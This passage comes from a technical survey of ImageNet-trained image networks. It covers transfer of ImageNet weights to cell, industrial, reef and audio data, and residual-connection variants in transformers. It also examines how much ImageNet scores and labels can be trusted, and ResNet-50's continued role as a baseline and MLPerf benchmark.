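| ImageNet with labels | 62.0% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet without labels | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Embryos without labels | 86.4% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, then embryos, without labels | 83.0% | 66.8% |

The defects can be subtle, and training on ImageNet doesn't require a network to notice them. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five learning rates, except the 27.1% for ImageNet labels, which averages only three because the team excluded two runs that failed to converge. With all the labels, networks trained from random weights did about as well as those with any self-supervised pre-training, at 88% to 89%. Pre-training on embryos therefore saved labelling work but hardly raised the final accuracy.

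Yamachui Sitcheu, Fetescu and colleagues (2026), in *IFC-SSL-Bench*, tested whether ImageNet weights are a good starting point for self-supervised training on a field's own images. They used imaging flow cytometry, in which cells stream past a fast camera. On 315,416 images of red blood cells, starting from ImageNet weights raised the median macro F1 of a linear classifier by 22.5 points. On images of contacts between immune cells, starting from random weights was 2.0 points better.

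The team's explanation is that blood cell shapes resemble ordinary objects more than the fluorescent images of immune cells do. The immune cell collection is also nine times larger, with 2.89 million images, which would make good starting weights less important. The effect of ImageNet weights also depended on the network. When the team trained on the immune cell labels alone, these weights lowered ResNet-50's score from 0.870 to 0.752 but raised that of a small ConvNeXt from 0.802 to 0.889. The best score, 0.930, came from a ConvNeXt that started from random weights and trained on the field's own unlabelled images before fine-tuning.

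*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of weights for the same small ConvNeXt. One set came from training on ImageNet labels, and the other from training the network to imitate DINOv3, which had been trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Higher scores mean better segmentation or detection.

| Dataset | Training images | Frozen, ImageNet | Frozen, DINOv3 | Fine-tuned, ImageNet | Fine-tuned, DINOv3 |
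|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 5,332 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Rubber rings | 158 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft from above | 4,474 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| X-rays of metal castings | 706 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

After fine-tuning, DINOv3 was ahead on the three sets of colour images and behind on the X-rays. Gharbage and colleagues ran each setting only once, so leads of one or two points could be chance, especially for the rubber rings, where the test used 39 images. Their text mentions gains of more than ten points on the segmentation tasks, but their results table has none above 2.3. The gap on the X-rays with frozen features is too large to dismiss as chance. They attribute it to the difference between X-rays and web photographs, but ImageNet consists of web photographs too, so the way DINOv3 learns must also play a part.

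A frozen network of this type did better under water. In *How many labels do you need?*, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) trained programs to detect fish at 19 reef sites and tested them at a twentieth, rotating through all 20. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored a macro F1 of 0.70 with only a linear classifier trained on top. A fully fine-tuned EfficientNet-B4 with ImageNet weights scored 0.67, and a frozen ResNet-50 scored 0.56. The difference between DINOv2 and EfficientNet-B4 could easily be due to chance.

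In the test with new species and sites, DINOv2's advantage over ResNet-50 shrank as the number of labelled pictures grew. With one labelled picture per class, frozen DINOv2 averaged 46% accuracy and frozen ResNet-50 35%. With ten pictures the scores were 73% and 71%, and with a hundred they were 85% and 84%. DINOv2 is also a larger network with a different design, so its lead with few labels cannot be attributed to pre-training alone.

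### Sound as an image

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along one axis, pitch along the other and loudness shown as brightness. In *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* (2017), Hershey and colleagues at Google trained slightly modified versions of the ImageNet networks, starting from random weights, on spectrograms of the soundtracks of 70 million YouTube videos. Each spectrogram covered about a second. After the same number of training steps, mean average precision was 0.058 for a fully connected network, 0.115 for AlexNet, 0.161 for VGG, 0.181 for Inception-v3 and 0.182 for ResNet-50.

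The designs thus ranked almost exactly as they do on photographs. The ranking could have differed, because convolution treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. That suits the time axis, but a sound moved up the pitch axis may be a different sound.

Weights learned from ImageNet can be useful even for sound. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021), in *AST: Audio Spectrogram Transformer*, started from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and averaged its first-layer weights over the three colour channels, since a spectrogram has only one. ImageNet pretraining raised mean average precision from 0.366 to 0.459 on AudioSet, a collection of about two million short clips, and from 0.148 to 0.347 with only about 20,000 training clips.

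### When ImageNet weights help

The number of labelled images is the best guide to how much ImageNet weights will help. Convolutional networks gained most from these weights with a few thousand labels, and usually gained little with more than about 50,000 if training lasted long enough. Transformers still gained with hundreds of thousands of labels and, for sound, even with two million.

How much images differ from ordinary photographs is a weaker guide than one might expect to whether ImageNet weights will help. The weights helped with mammograms and spectrograms, and on X-rays of castings they beat weights trained on a far larger collection. They did badly on zebrafish embryos, where the alternative was pre-training on more than 100,000 images from the same source. A team with that many unlabelled images of its own should probably try self-supervised training on them. With about ten thousand,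 as in the camera trap study, ImageNet is the safer starting point.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 seem most useful for colour photographs with very few labels, or as a starting point for fine-tuning. These rules are tentative because most of the studies changed the images, the network and the type of pre-training at the same time.

### The residual connection outside vision

The part of ResNet that spread furthest was the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), has one around every attention step and every feed-forward step. In the original version, a normalization follows each addition:

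x ← Norm(x + F(x))

OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 moved the normalization inside the branch:

x ← x + F(Norm(x))

Kaiming He and colleagues had made the same change to ResNet in 2016, also to keep the path from the first layer to the last uninterrupted. GPT-3 has 96 layers of two steps each, so it performs 192 such additions in a row.

In a transformer, residual connections also preserve each word's own vector, which counteracts an effect of attention. Each attention step averages information across words, so repeated steps tend to make the words' vectors alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that in a network of attention layers alone, the vectors become identical extremely quickly as depth grows.

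Game programs adopted the whole ResNet design. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) treats a Go board as an image of 19 by 19 points with 17 channels, which record the recent positions and whose turn it is. The image passes through 19 or 39 residual blocks, and the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In DeepMind's comparison, replacing the earlier convolutional network with a residual one added over 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games against the older version. The older network had only 12 convolutional layers, so the gain came from greater depth as well as from the residual connections that made the deeper network trainable. The first AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used 220 residual blocks to estimate distances between pairs of amino acids.

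For years the connection itself stayed the same in language models, but since 2024 several companies have tried to improve it. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance replaced the single vector that runs through the network with several parallel ones, typically four. If X holds the four vectors as rows, each step computes

X ← A·X + b·F(c·X)

where c combines the four vectors into one input for the layer, b distributes the layer's output among them, and the 4 by 4 matrix A mixes them. The network learns all three. In one of ByteDance's tests, a model with seven billion parameters learned 1.8 times as fast.

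An ordinary residual connection passes x on unchanged, but here the signal is multiplied by a different matrix A at every step, so it can again grow or shrink out of control. In *mHC*, Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that these multiplications amplified signals up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. They therefore forced the entries of A to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one. The product of such matrices has the same property, so mixing can't inflate the total signal.

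DeepSeek's method enforces the rule only approximately in practice. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the model scored 51.0, compared with 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections and 43.8 for the ordinary residual connection. Training took 6.7% longer.

In *Attention Residuals* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi team changed how residual connections combine layer outputs. An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output to a running total with the same weight, so each new layer contributes a smaller share as the total grows. In the Kimi team's design, each layer uses attention to weight the outputs of earlier layers. A practical version saves memory by grouping the layers into blocks and attending only to the blocks' totals. In the team's scaling tests, this version matched an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute.

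## What an ImageNet score shows and what it does not

Nearly every comparison of these networks rests on their accuracy on the same test photographs. ResNet-152's score of 78.3% on the 50,000 validation images measures how accurately it classifies those images. People usually want to conclude further that the network would do as well on similar photographs, that it would do well on other collections, or that it is good at image classification in general. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat these as separate inferences, each with its own conditions. They borrow the approach from psychological testing, where inferring a trait such as intelligence from a test score requires a separate argument.

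| Inference | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score holds for new images from the same source | The test images had no influence on the network, form a random sample and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The score holds for other datasets | Results are similar on related tasks and image sources, and other measures of accuracy agree |
| Conceptualization | The score holds for image classification as such | The task captures what classification involves, the images represent the classes, and the measure reflects success |

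If the evidence for a condition is weak, researchers can still make a narrower claim. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka defend the ranking of networks but not their absolute scores.

### New photographs from the same source

The first inference is open to doubt because, by 2019, researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the public validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images to check whether this had inflated the scores.

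The team took candidate images from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's own, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each image and selected it if it showed the given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who selected it. The grids also contained original validation images, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too, and then choose new images with the same spread of frequencies in each class.

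| Method | Original top-1 accuracy | New top-1 accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every network lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. For the best network, top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which undoes about five years of progress. A straight line fits the results well:

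new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. With L for the error, S and S′ for the old and new test images, and D and D′ for the wider populations behind them,

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last part, chance in drawing the new images, accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. The first part is overfitting to the old test images. If it were the main cause, later networks should have suffered more, because their designers had more earlier scores to learn from, and their gains on the old images would have shrunk on the new ones. With a slope of 1.11, the gains grew slightly instead. That leaves the middle part, a difference between the two kinds of images.

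The team found direct support for this by drawing two more test sets from the same candidates. On the first new set, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73, accuracy averaged 11.8 points below the original. On a set with a frequency of 0.85 it was 3.2 points below, and on the most often selected images, at 0.93, it was 2.1 points above. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, so the choice of how many workers must agree can move a score by about 14 points.

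The original images have a selection frequency of only 0.71, yet they are easier than new ones at 0.73. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributes this to measurement noise. An image that 60% of all workers would select has a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. The Flickr candidates include many such doubtful images, while ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. A new image with eight votes is therefore more likely than an original one to be a doubtful image that got those votes by chance, so the matched set is harder than its measured frequency suggests. This supports the explanation that the new images are harder, but it also means that part of the drop came from the way the team rebuilt the set.

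Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the order survives. Suppose the difficulty of images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a network of skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every score but keeps the networks in the same order. Applying the inverse of Φ to the scores in the table gives a drop of 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.34 for ResNet-152 and 0.36 for PNASNet. On this scale the better networks lose at least as much as the others, so their smaller losses in percentage points are not good evidence that they are more robust. For the same reason, the slope of 1.11 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, although overfitting that grew strongly from year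 to year would still have shown up. The experiment can't rule out overfitting that affects every network by the same amount, as the team acknowledges.

### The same ranking on a different dataset

The rebuilt set still had ImageNet's classes, source and labelling method. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed all three. They chose 1,000 other nouns from WordNet and took about 1,000 images for each from LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion captioned web images. They used a language model to pick the images whose captions best matched each noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, and the dataset has no groups of similar classes like ImageNet's dog breeds.

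They then trained nine networks on these images from random weights, with the same limited amount of hyperparameter tuning for each. The networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, from worst to best: AlexNet, VGG-19, MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-161, Inception-v3, ResNet-152, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNetV2-L. The relative gains over AlexNet also matched. Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, roughly a factor of 1.5 on both.

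The progress on the two datasets looks less similar when measured by error, which fell by about two thirds on ImageNet but only one third on ImageNot. The ratio of accuracies is still a reasonable measure if many of ImageNot's labels are wrong. For example, if no network could predict 30% of the labels, every accuracy would be 70% of what it would otherwise have been, and the ratios would stay the same. Salaudeen and Hardt did not measure how many labels are wrong, so this explanation is only plausible.

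The result is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet did not depend on its particular classes or its careful labelling. It is weaker evidence about architecture alone, because each network kept most of its own training recipe. AlexNet and ResNet-152 were set to train for 90 passes over the data with plain settings, while ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 were set to train for 600 passes with mixup and CutMix. All nine designs had also already succeeded on ImageNet. Nobody knows whether researchers who spent the 2010s on ImageNot instead would have found a better design among those discarded because of their ImageNet scores.

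ImageNet was still the better dataset for pre-training. Frozen features learned on ImageNet gave clearly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than those learned on ImageNot, so labels good enough for ranking networks may be too noisy for training a backbone.

### Dataset bias

Researchers were already worried about differences between image collections before AlexNet. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to tell which of twelve datasets an image came from. With hand-designed features, it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. On cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it reached 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech 101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

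Torralba and Efros also trained a "car" classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. The ImageNet classifier had an average precision of 57.4 on ImageNet's own images and 34.4 on the others. They suspected that datasets differ in which images the collectors searched for, how photographers frame an object, how labellers understand a word, and which images serve as examples of "not a car". Such comparisons also depend on how hard each test set is. The ImageNet classifier for "person" did better on the other datasets than on its own (33.9 against 20.7), mainly because two of them were very easy.

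Larger collections did not remove these differences. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with three web collections of 12 million to a billion images. A small ConvNeXt named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 83.8% for ResNet-50, 77.8% for AlexNet and 33.3% for random guessing. The ConvNeXt's accuracy rose to 92.7% when ImageNet replaced one of the three. When the researchers instead split a single dataset at random, the network could memorize the training images but could not classify new ones, so it must have found real differences between the original collections. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that networks can still tell the collections apart from object outlines or boxes alone, so the differences go beyond colour and compression.

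Such bias lowers accuracy when a network is used on another collection without retraining. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet's classes from LAION captions. Images within a class were much more alike in ImageNet than in the new version, and ImageNet-trained networks did significantly worse on the new version. But architectures can rank in the same order even on datasets that look very different. A network can distinguish ImageNet from ImageNot with 97% accuracy, yet the ranking of architectures is identical on both.

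### Texture, corruption and context

A network can also reach a high score with cues that people would not rely on. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figure was 22%. Texture is enough to recognize most ImageNet photographs, so training does little to make a network learn shape.

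Hendrycks and Dietterich tested ImageNet networks on validation images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to about 39%. AlexNet's accuracy was lower still, but both networks lost about the same share of their clean-image accuracy. Accuracy falls similarly on ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Salaudeen and Hardt put the loss for standard ImageNet networks at 40 to 45%.

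Later networks improved on some of these tests. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with people on distorted images. The best networks, most of them trained on very large image collections, outperformed people on most of the distortions but still failed on different images than people did. In 2023 a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters classified images by shape rather than texture in 87% of cases. These weaknesses are therefore typical of networks trained in the usual way on ImageNet-1k and do not affect all image classifiers equally.

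Some of this dependence remains in recent networks. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) marked the validation images that show a toy, drawing or other imitation instead of the real object. On the 410 such images with a single valid class, EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, scored 9.8 points below its average for single-class images, and DINOv3 scored 7.3 points below its own. Three language models that also accept images scored only 1.3 to 2.3 points below theirs. When the team cropped the images tightly around each object, the accuracy of EVA-02, a vision transformer and the best classifier in the study, fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Many of these crops are small and hard to make out, but accuracy was still only 77.8% when the team widened them as far as possible without including another labelled object, so some of the score on whole photographs must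 come from the surroundings.

### What the labels measure

Generalizing from dataset scores to image classification as a whole depends on the labels being right answers. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, usually the search term used to find it, and the top-5 rule only crudely makes up for this. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer on a street, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct, while five guesses that include two similar breeds and the mailbox beside the dog, but not the labelled breed, count as an error.

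Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, rechecked the validation labels. They collected label suggestions from several networks and kept the original label where all the networks agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each suggested label. The new set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team left out the remaining 3,163 images because they ended up with no label. A network's answer now counted as correct if it matched any of an image's labels.

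Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Recht and colleagues had found that gains carried over in full, but they had collected new labels with the old method. A network that had learned the quirks of that method would keep its advantage on their test set but lose it under Beyer's labels.

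There is good evidence that networks learned such quirks. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Naming one of the valid objects at random would match the original "desktop computer" label 30% of the time. VGG-16 matched it 60% of the time, and two of the best networks 71%. Some of the networks' advantage over random choice may be legitimate, if the label tends to go to the most prominent object, but predicting which object was labeled is a different skill from recognizing what is in the picture.

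Volkov and colleagues went further and relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch, without assuming that agreement between networks and the old label was enough. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, drew a box around every object that stood out, and rewrote class definitions that did not fit the pictures. The result, ReImageNet, divides the images as follows:

| | Images | Share |
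|---|---|---|
| One valid class, same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, without the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to the 12% of labels that are wrong, and the two rows with several classes add up to the 33.3% of images with more than one right answer. Someone who recognized every object perfectly but named a valid one at random would match the original labels on all of the first row and at most half of the second, which is at most 73% of all images. Networks that score 90% must therefore have learned which object the labellers meant.

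The 12% is an estimate, because the annotators were not wildlife experts and could see suggestions from other models. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with the labels of Beyer and colleagues. After leaving out uncertain cases, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues. The two agree about whether a label is right on 86% of images, so only about 6% of the labels are wrong according to both. The earlier checks that found 99.7% of images correct tested only whether the named object was present.

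### Who gains from corrected labels

The next table compares top-1 accuracy on the original labels and on ReImageNet, excluding images with no valid class. Multimodal language models are chatbots that accept images as well as text, and those in the table date from early 2026 or before.

| Model | How it learned the classes | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |
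| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised, then ImageNet labels | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| SigLIP 2 | Image captions | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |

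Every model's score could have risen, because the new labels accept several answers for a third of the images. EVA-02's score did not rise, because it also lost the points it had earned by matching wrong original labels. EVA-02 predicts a valid class for about a third of the 4,150 images that have a wrong original label and at least one valid class. The published accuracies imply that it predicts the wrong original label for at least another third, although it had not trained on these images. It probably learned the same confusions from the training set. In some cases, EVA-02 and the original label may also be right and the new annotators wrong.

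The language models had no such training, so many of their good answers counted as errors under the old labels. They still score far lower after the correction, even on images with one valid class and a correct original label, where GPT-5.4 scores 80.9% and EVA-02 scores 96.9%.

Scores for language models also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave LLaVA-OneVision the full list of 1,000 class names and told it to choose one. It scored 43.4% on the original labels of 625 classes when only exact matches counted, and 52.7% when the team replaced answers that were not on the list with the closest class name. It scored 62.0% when it described the image freely and a program then found the closest class name. Multiple-choice questions with four options make the task much easier and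 inflate the scores.

On a partial version of the new labels, Kisel and colleagues report gains of up to 10.8 points for language models. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 narrowed from 13.7 points to 7.7. But they counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid class, which could account for as much as 4.3 points of a gain. The later study left these images out, so its estimate of 5 to 6 points is better, though it also tested different models and all 1,000 classes.

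### Test sets made from failures

As scores rose, researchers built harder test sets by keeping images that existing networks got wrong. A correct prediction also counts as a miss when the label is wrong, so this method tends to collect mislabelled images. Guo tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 validation images that all of them missed. According to ReImageNet, 61% of these are mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. The 1,892 images include about a fifth of all the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

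ImageNet-Hard, a published test set of this kind, takes about half of its images from ImageNet. For 32% of those he could check, Guo found that none of the accepted labels was correct. Accepting only the classes actually in the picture changed the best network's accuracy by one point and moved the top ten networks by at most two places. That network lost credit for some wrong answers and gained it for right ones, so a small change in the total can hide many changes on individual images.

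Filtering does not always have this effect. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filtering. A blind check estimated that 10% of the labels were wrong, a share no higher than ImageNet's. The check had one annotator and 140 usable images, so the estimate has a range of 5% to 16%. Volkov and colleagues had claimed that the error rate in six derived test sets, including ImageNet-A and the set of Recht and colleagues, is 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's. But they scored ImageNet with corrected labels and the derived sets with uncorrected ones, which makes the derived sets look worse.

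### A one-point lead near the top

Suppose two networks score 90% and 91% on the validation set. The lead is 500 images out of 50,000. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on about 9,000 images, and the standard error of the difference would be about

√9,000 ≈ 95 images, or 0.19 points

Real networks tend to fail on the same images, which makes the standard error of the difference between two networks' scores smaller still. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 3,000 images, the standard error is about 55 images, or 0.11 points. A one-point lead is thus five to nine standard errors, too many for chance in the choice of photographs to explain. For small leads, chance in training is a bigger concern. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times, the scores spanned half a point.

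Label error, by contrast, does not average out over more images. According to ReImageNet, about 6,000 of the original labels are wrong. If a network matches the wrong label on 500 more of these images than its rival does, or one in twelve, it gains the whole 500-image lead without recognizing anything better. Counting only the labels that both relabellings reject still leaves about 3,200 such images, more than six times the lead.

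Correcting the labels tends to shrink, but not erase, the lead of one network over another that learned from the same labels. EVA-02 is 1.51 points ahead of EfficientNet-L2 on the original labels and 0.86 points ahead on the corrected ones. On the 28,685 images with one valid class and a correct label, it is ahead by about 260 images, roughly a third of its original lead. If the networks were trained in different ways, their order can change. EfficientNetV2 beats SigLIP 2 by 1.25 points on the original labels and trails it by 0.20 on the corrected ones, a difference too small to show which network is better.

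Label errors and variation between training runs are too small to explain the 20-point gap between AlexNet and ResNet-152. A claim based on a one-point difference at 90% accuracy, however, needs repeated training runs and a second score on corrected labels.

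## Why these networks stayed the standard comparison

By 2026, anyone could download an image network more than ten percentage points more accurate than the ResNet-50 of 2015, and several studies had shown that many of ImageNet's labels were wrong. Researchers still reported scores on those labels, and many still used ResNet-50 as their baseline. One reason is that the comparison takes little work. A team can download the network, change one part, and compare the result with a well-known score.

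### Free code and weights

After Krizhevsky published cuda-convnet in 2012, other groups could train a network like AlexNet, but they still needed the graphics cards, the images and about a week. Trained weights let them skip the training. The Berkeley group behind DeCAF released its weights in 2013, and one of its members, Yangqing Jia, then wrote Caffe, a faster program for graphics cards. According to its 2014 paper, Caffe could process over 40 million images a day on one card, more than ten times as many as DeCAF on an eight-core computer.

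Caffe's developers also kept a public collection of trained networks, the Model Zoo. Each entry had one file that described the layers and another with the weights. The collection included Oxford's VGG networks and Berkeley's copies of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Microsoft released three ResNets in the same format. A laboratory could therefore replace one contest network with another by changing two files.

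Later libraries kept these networks available. PyTorch's image library, torchvision, has versions of all four. Keras, another popular library, has VGG, ResNet and Inception-v3, but neither AlexNet nor GoogLeNet.

The copies are not identical. In the original ResNet-50, some 1 by 1 filters move two positions at a time and so skip three quarters of the grid. A version that Facebook published in 2016 moves this step to the 3 by 3 filters, which together cover every position. PyTorch adopted the change, and engineers call the result ResNet-50 v1.5. The network's "known" score therefore depends on who trained the copy:

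| Version of ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy, one crop |
|---|---|
| Keras | 74.9% |
| Microsoft's original release | 75.3% |
| PyTorch, older weights | 76.1% |
| Reference version for the MLPerf speed test | 76.5% |
| PyTorch, newer weights | 80.9% |

ResNet was also easy to modify. Apart from the first and last layers, a ResNet consists of four groups of identical blocks, so the block type and the number of blocks in each group describe almost the whole network. ResNet-50 has groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3 bottleneck blocks, ResNet-101 has 3, 4, 23 and 3, and ResNet-152 has 3, 8, 36 and 3. ResNeXt and SENet changed the block and kept the rest, so readers could see what was new and how much accuracy it added.

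### Citations

In April 2025 the journal *Nature* used five databases to rank the most-cited papers of the century. The ResNet paper came first and could become the most-cited paper of all time within five years, Victoria Bela reports in the *South China Morning Post*. Its citation count ranged from roughly 100,000 to 250,000 across the databases. AlexNet came eighth, one place behind the paper that introduced the transformer, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

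These numbers show how widely researchers know the papers, but they are weaker evidence of how often new methods are compared with these networks. A paper on language models may cite ResNet for the residual connection, and a hospital study may cite it because the study used ResNet's weights. AlexNet ranks eighth, although few new methods are still compared with it. Download counts have a similar weakness, because an automated software test that fetches the weights can count as a download.

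### A speed test for hardware

ResNet-50 also became a standard way to measure how fast computers train and run neural networks. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained it in one hour on 256 graphics processors (*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*). To keep that many processors busy, they increased the batch from 256 images to 8,192. This reduced the number of training steps from about 450,000 to 14,000, so each step had to change the weights more.

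Suppose a network takes k steps on small batches with learning rate ε, and the gradients are g₁ to g_k. If the weights change little in between, one step on all k batches together has nearly the same effect, provided the learning rate is k times as large:

ε · (g₁ + … + g_k) = kε · (g₁ + … + g_k)/k

The fraction on the right is the average gradient over the large batch. Here k is 32, so the learning rate rose from 0.1 to 3.2. The approximation is poor at the start of training, when the weights change quickly, so the team raised the rate gradually over the first five passes. The final top-1 error was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for the small batch. Because other groups knew what a properly trained ResNet-50 should score, they could see that the faster training had barely reduced accuracy.

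The industry group MLCommons turned such races into a formal test, MLPerf. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the training suite measures how long a computer takes to train a given model to a target quality. The target for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 75.90% accuracy. Every company in the closed division has to use the same model, so none can win by choosing an easier one. Training time varies between runs, so MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest and averages the rest, which still leaves an uncertainty of about 2.5% for image tests.

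The training suite no longer includes ResNet-50, which MLCommons last offered in version 4.1, in late 2024. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists results for version 6.0, from June 2026, on five language models, an image generator and a recommendation system. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* confirms that the suite had seven tests. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) does not name image classification among the areas in version 6.1, released in November, either.

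The network is probably too small for this purpose now. The usual 90 passes over ImageNet-1k take about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. NVIDIA's largest entry in version 6.0 used 8,192 processors. If each did 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could in theory finish in a third of a second. In practice the 14,000 steps have to run in sequence, so the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

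ResNet-50 lasted longer in MLPerf's other main suite, which measures how fast a computer runs a trained model. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists ResNet-50 among the suite's tests in all ten rounds from 2020 to early 2025. Over the same period, MLCommons replaced the object detectors, the recommendation model and the data for medical segmentation. AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (April 2025) reported that the language model Llama 2 70B had overtaken ResNet-50 as the test with the most submissions.

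Version 5.1 of MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, released in September 2025, still included ResNet-50 among its eight tests for small devices outside data centers. It describes three ways to run the network: timing single images, timing groups of eight, and processing at least 24,576 images as fast as possible. Companies may use less precise arithmetic to gain speed, but the network must keep at least 99% of its original 76.46% accuracy, or about 75.7%. A network of this size is still a realistic load for a camera or a factory sensor.

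### Outdated baselines

A well-known score is convenient, but it can be out of date. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, Google, 2019) reported that EfficientNet-B4 raised top-1 accuracy from ResNet-50's 76.3% to 82.6% with a similar amount of computation. But the two networks were trained differently. EfficientNet-B4 used automatically chosen image distortions, stochastic depth and 380-by-380-pixel images, while the ResNet-50 score came from an older training recipe with 224-pixel images.

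With the 2021 training recipe of Wightman and colleagues, ResNet-50 reaches 80.4% accuracy on 224-pixel images, which reduces EfficientNet-B4's lead from 6.3 points to 2.2. The real difference between the designs could be somewhat larger, since a newer recipe might improve EfficientNet too.

The count of operations was misleading as well. *Revisiting ResNets* reports that, on Google's own chips, retrained ResNets of various sizes were 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of similar accuracy, although the ResNets need more multiplications. EfficientNet saves arithmetic with filters that each cover a single channel, but these filters make poor use of processors built for large, regular calculations. EfficientNet was still a good design, especially where memory for weights is scarce, but the comparison with an old ResNet-50 made it look better than it was.

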